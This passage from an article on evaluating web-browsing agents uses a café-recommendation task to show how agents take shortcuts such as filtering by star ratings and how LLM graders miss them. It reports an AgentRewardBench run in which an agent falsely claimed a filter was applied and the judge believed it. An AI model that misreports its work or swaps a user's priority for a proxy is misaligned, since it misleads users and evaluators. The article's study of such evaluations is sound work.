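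Even these intervals are too narrow if the tester wants to know about cafés in general. Suppose the 100 runs are five runs on each of 20 café sets, and the results for the same set have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the ± 8 points become ± 14. Li and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole tasks, with all their repetitions, to calculate their intervals. For the same total number of runs, it would usually be better to use more café sets and run each one fewer times.

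### What the equal scores hide

The two agents need different remedies. The filtering agent found the oldest café 81 times out of 100 when the user asked for it directly, so it can read a founding year, but it didn't turn "tradition" into something to check. It chose Halo Coffee 78 times for the user who values tradition and 84 times for the user with no priority, a difference well within chance. A user could get much better results by rewording the request, or a developer could make the agent list what it will check and follow that list.

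The reading agent already checks the right things but gets them wrong. Rewording the request raised its score only from 46 to 58. A better way of keeping notes would help it more, but a developer who saw only the 49% couldn't know that.

The equal scores also depend on the mix of tasks. The swapped version is an agreement case, in which the top-rated café is also the best fit, and half of the tradition runs were of this kind. If a share *a* of a benchmark's tasks are agreement cases, an agent's success rate is

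*S* = *a* × *S*(agreement) + (1 − *a*) × *S*(conflict)

If 90% of the cases were agreement cases, the filtering agent would score 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 12 = 78.6%, and the reading agent 51.4%. If only 10% were, they would score 19.4% and 46.6%. So on a benchmark made up mostly of agreement cases, a developer who picks the higher-scoring agent may well get the one that gives less weight to the user's priorities. Easy tasks can also inflate a shortcut's score in other ways. For example, a single Google query per task solved half of a WebVoyager sample.

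If Halo Coffee instead won 78% of the time before the swap and 75% after it, ratings could explain very little of its success. The tester should then check whether it won mainly when it was at the top of the list, which would suggest that layout decides the choice.

An agent might also tick the star filter, open the pages of all four remaining cafés, and recommend The Copper Kettle. The agent's filter loss is 50% and its evidence coverage is 4 out of 5. The filter removed the best option, but this isn't a shortcut, and many users would be happy with the result.

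The hardest pattern to interpret is a large rating effect with high coverage. An agent with this pattern has read about every café and still gives ratings a lot of weight, which may be a sensible compromise for someone who also cares about the coffee. The test can measure that weight, but only the user can say whether it is right. One way to measure it is to make the lower-rated café older in steps until the agent switches to it, much as price-equivalent audits raise a price in steps.

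### Grading the process as well as the outcome

A program can compute all four measures from the logs of a site that the tester controls. CAVEAT's outcome score needs no judgment either, since Li and colleagues read the purchased product from the order record. But someone still has to decide whether the agent's idea of tradition was reasonable and whether its choice followed from what it read. On a website the tester doesn't control, someone also has to work out from screenshots what the agent saw.

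Increasingly, that someone is another language model. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a grader called the Universal Verifier, which gives each run two scores. The outcome score is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the share of points the agent earned on a list of criteria, or rubric:

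process score = points earned / points available

The grader counts only the criteria that apply to the run. If the user asks for "organic blueberries, or non-organic if there are none", the grader drops the criterion for whichever case didn't arise.

For the café task, a rubric might give 2 points for choosing a checkable sign of tradition, 4 for looking up that sign for most of the cafés, and 4 for basing the recommendation on it. Suppose an agent writes that it will look for family-owned cafés but then filters by stars instead, and picks Lindqvist's because the ratings are swapped. It succeeds on outcome, but its process score is 2/10, or 0.2. Another agent plans the same search and does it, but the page for Lindqvist's won't load, so it recommends The Copper Kettle. It could earn all 10 points even though it missed the best café.

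Rosset and colleagues separated the scores mainly because of cases like the page that won't load. Their grader doesn't deduct process points for things outside the agent's control, such as a login wall or an out-of-stock product. It does deduct points for giving up after one attempt, claiming success without evidence, or choosing the wrong item. A test for shortcuts needs the same separation, but mostly to catch careless agents that reach the right result by luck.

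Such rubrics could penalize a sound choice or reward a shortcut. The Universal Verifier's list of execution errors includes "not using available filters". That makes sense when the user wants a laptop under $1,000, but a grader that applied it to the café task might mark down the agent that opened all five pages. Rosset and colleagues also found that language models often add requirements to a rubric that the user never stated. For a café, a likely addition is "has good reviews", which would give points for the shortcut the test is meant to detect. The tester should read the rubric and remove any such items before grading starts.

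### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared their grader with people on two sets of runs, all by the small agent Fara-7B. Their own experts labeled 140 runs, and outside annotators labeled another 106. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the two sides agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If a grader agrees with a person 80% of the time and chance would give 60%, κ is 0.5. The table also includes two earlier graders, WebVoyager's grader and WebJudge from *An Illusion of Progress*.

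| Compared with people | Outcome, in-house labels | Outcome, outside labels | Process, in-house labels | Process, outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's grader | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| WebJudge | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Another person | | 0.53–0.57 | | 0.36–0.45 |

The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as well as the outside annotators agreed with one another. Running the two older graders on the Universal Verifier's model closed at most part of the gap, so most of its advantage comes from its design. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run, whereas WebJudge, for example, uses a handful of screenshots for the entire task.

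But agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other isn't a high standard for process scores, where that agreement is only about 0.4. People evidently have different ideas of what a well-executed run looks like, even when the instructions are fairly clear, and a priority like "I value tradition" is unlikely to make agreement easier. This is a good reason to count opened pages with a program where possible and use graders only for what a program can't count.

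A passing outcome score is also less reliable when success is rare. On the runs that outside annotators labeled, the Universal Verifier passed only 8% of the failures. But because most of the runs were failures, the published rates imply that nearly 40% of the runs it passed were failures according to the annotators. A developer who trained an agent on the passed runs would be training it on many bad examples.

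An agent's reported success rate can depend heavily on the grader. Fara-7B succeeded on 74.6% of WebVoyager's tasks according to the benchmark's own grader, but on 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier.

### Testing the graders

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs for *AgentRewardBench* by agents based on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had experts label each one. They then tested 12 language-model judges. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures.

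Fixed rules had higher precision (83.8%) but recognized only 55.9% of the successes. In one task, the rule accepted only "Acadia National Park" and would fail an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. A café test that accepts only the string "Lindqvist's" could likewise fail an agent that names the right café in a full sentence.

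Those judges and agents are now old. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 are better guides to current graders, though both use desktop tasks rather than shopping.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals and collected 67,264 human labels on individual steps. Their best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with people on whether the agent completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, almost as often as a second person did (95.6%). It was much worse at judging whether a single step made progress (74.7 out of 100, compared with 94.1 for people) and whether a subgoal was feasible (61.9, compared with 91.6).

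For the café test, this suggests asking a judge narrow questions with definite answers. "Did the page showing who owns Birch Street Espresso appear before the agent made its recommendation?" is close to asking whether a subgoal was completed. "Did this click help find a traditional café?" is closer to asking about progress, and the answers will be less reliable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks whose subgoals have to happen in order, but an agent can open five café pages in any order, so the tester would have to count them as a set.

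Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested judges in *AgentHorizon* using recordings that people made of themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions. The researchers swapped the recordings within pairs, so each swapped recording shows competent work on the wrong request. The benchmark has 523 correct pairings and 850 wrong ones. On the harder items, the best judge was GPT-5.5 running in the coding tool Codex. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and wrong pairings, was 80.9%.

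When the researchers left out the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B classified 98.9% of the recordings as successful, including the swapped ones. A recording of competent work contains no sign that the work answers the wrong request. The café shortcut is similar, because searching, filtering by stars and recommending Halo Coffee would be flawless work if the user had wanted the highest-rated café.

A tester can check a grader the same way before trusting it. They give the grader a recording of an agent finding the highest-rated café, once with the original request and once with "I value tradition." A grader that passes both can't detect this shortcut.

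Judges also differ in the kind of mistake they make. On AgentHorizon's harder items, GPT-5.5 with Codex accepted 71.8% of the correct pairings and rejected 90.0% of the wrong ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole recording at once, accepted 93.8% and rejected 61.5%. If those rates carried over to an agent that is right in half of its runs, GPT-5.5 would pass 40.9% of the runs (0.5 × 71.8 + 0.5 × 10.0) and Qwen would pass 66.2%. Two agents' pass rates are therefore comparable only if the same judge graded both.

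The numbers from these benchmarks don't form a single trend, because each benchmark uses different tasks and a different measure. Their tasks also have fairly definite correct results, which makes them less useful for testing whether an agent served a broad value. Nobody seems to have tested how well graders agree with people on that question.

### Values with several valid readings

People might use "traditional café" to mean an old café, a family business, a place that makes coffee in the traditional way, or one with ties to a particular culture. A grader that accepts only one of these readings will mark some good choices as shortcuts.

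The simplest solution is to build conflict cases in which the same café wins on every reading the tester can think of. Lindqvist's wins on both age and family ownership, so it doesn't matter which of these the agent used. This gives clear results but leaves out the cases where a user would most need the agent's judgment.

Alternatively, the tester can accept any café that is best on at least one reasonable reading, but an agent that takes a shortcut may then pass by accident. If three of the five cafés are each best on some reading, an agent that picks at random will pass 60% of the time. The tester should report that figure alongside the agent's score and make sure that the top-rated café isn't one of the three.

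It would also help to ask two groups of people which cafés they would call traditional, one with the ratings hidden and the other with the ratings visible. If the group that sees the ratings is more likely to call the highly rated cafés traditional, then some people take high ratings as a sign of tradition, as the agent did. Simulated users are a poor replacement for real people in this step. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents on behalf of invented people with different backgrounds, warns that satisfaction ratings from simulated users can't replace feedback from real ones.

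### Graders that believe the agent

An agent that ticks the star filter may explain that high ratings suggest a long-established café, and a grader that reads this may believe it. In one AgentRewardBench run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run, although no filter was on.

As a precaution, the tester could hide the agent's reasoning from the grader and show only the request, the actions and the screenshots, but the reasoning may be the only place where the agent says how it interpreted tradition. The tester could instead grade each run with and without the reasoning, then examine the runs where the verdict changes. Rosset and colleagues do something similar when they score a rubric with and without the screenshots to expose false claims. They also write the rubric before the grader sees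 the run, since a model that writes the rubric while grading tends to invent criteria that suit what the agent did.

When Rosset and colleagues showed the outside annotators the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes they had missed, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation. In a café test, people should therefore give their own verdict before they see anyone else's, including the agent's.

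### Why counting steps isn't enough

Step counts are easy to get but a poor measure of careful search, and OSWorld-Pro gives further examples. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 108.7 steps per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53.3, yet they completed about the same share of tasks (76.4% and 74.8%). In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

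Evidence coverage avoids most of this. An agent that reloads the same café's page ten times has a coverage of one. Coverage can still mislead, since a page can appear on the screen without influencing the choice. To check for this, the tester can swap the founding years of two cafés, as with the ratings. If the agent opens every page but its choice doesn't follow the founding year, it probably isn't using what it reads.

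### Replicas and live sites

Swapping ratings requires a site the tester controls, and agents may behave differently there than on the real web. A replica usually has fewer options, fewer pop-ups and no advertisements that change daily. The number of options probably matters most. An agent that reads all five café pages in a test might resort to the star filter when a real site lists 400. The test should therefore include some long lists, with enough suitable cafés to make the filter loss informative.

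To make their replicas realistic, Li and colleagues had two researchers compare each one with the original platform until neither found a difference. They also copied the robot checks. These steps make the pages more believable, but they can't show that agents choose the same way on the replicas as on the originals.

Live sites have the opposite problem, because they change. A café can gain 50 reviews or close between two runs. In *PersonaTrail*, Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can infer a user's preferences from browsing history on 317 real websites. They recheck their tasks before each round of testing. A program replays the recorded route to the answer. If that fails, a language model looks for another route, and if it finds none, they drop the task from that round. This keeps the tasks possible, but the ratings and the order of the results can still change.

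*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of data-analysis tasks with live websites and frozen copies of some of them. The same arrangement would suit the café test. The tester would swap the ratings on the copy and run the ordinary requests on both versions. If an agent opens four café pages on the copy but only one on the live site, its results on the copy overstate how careful it will be for users.
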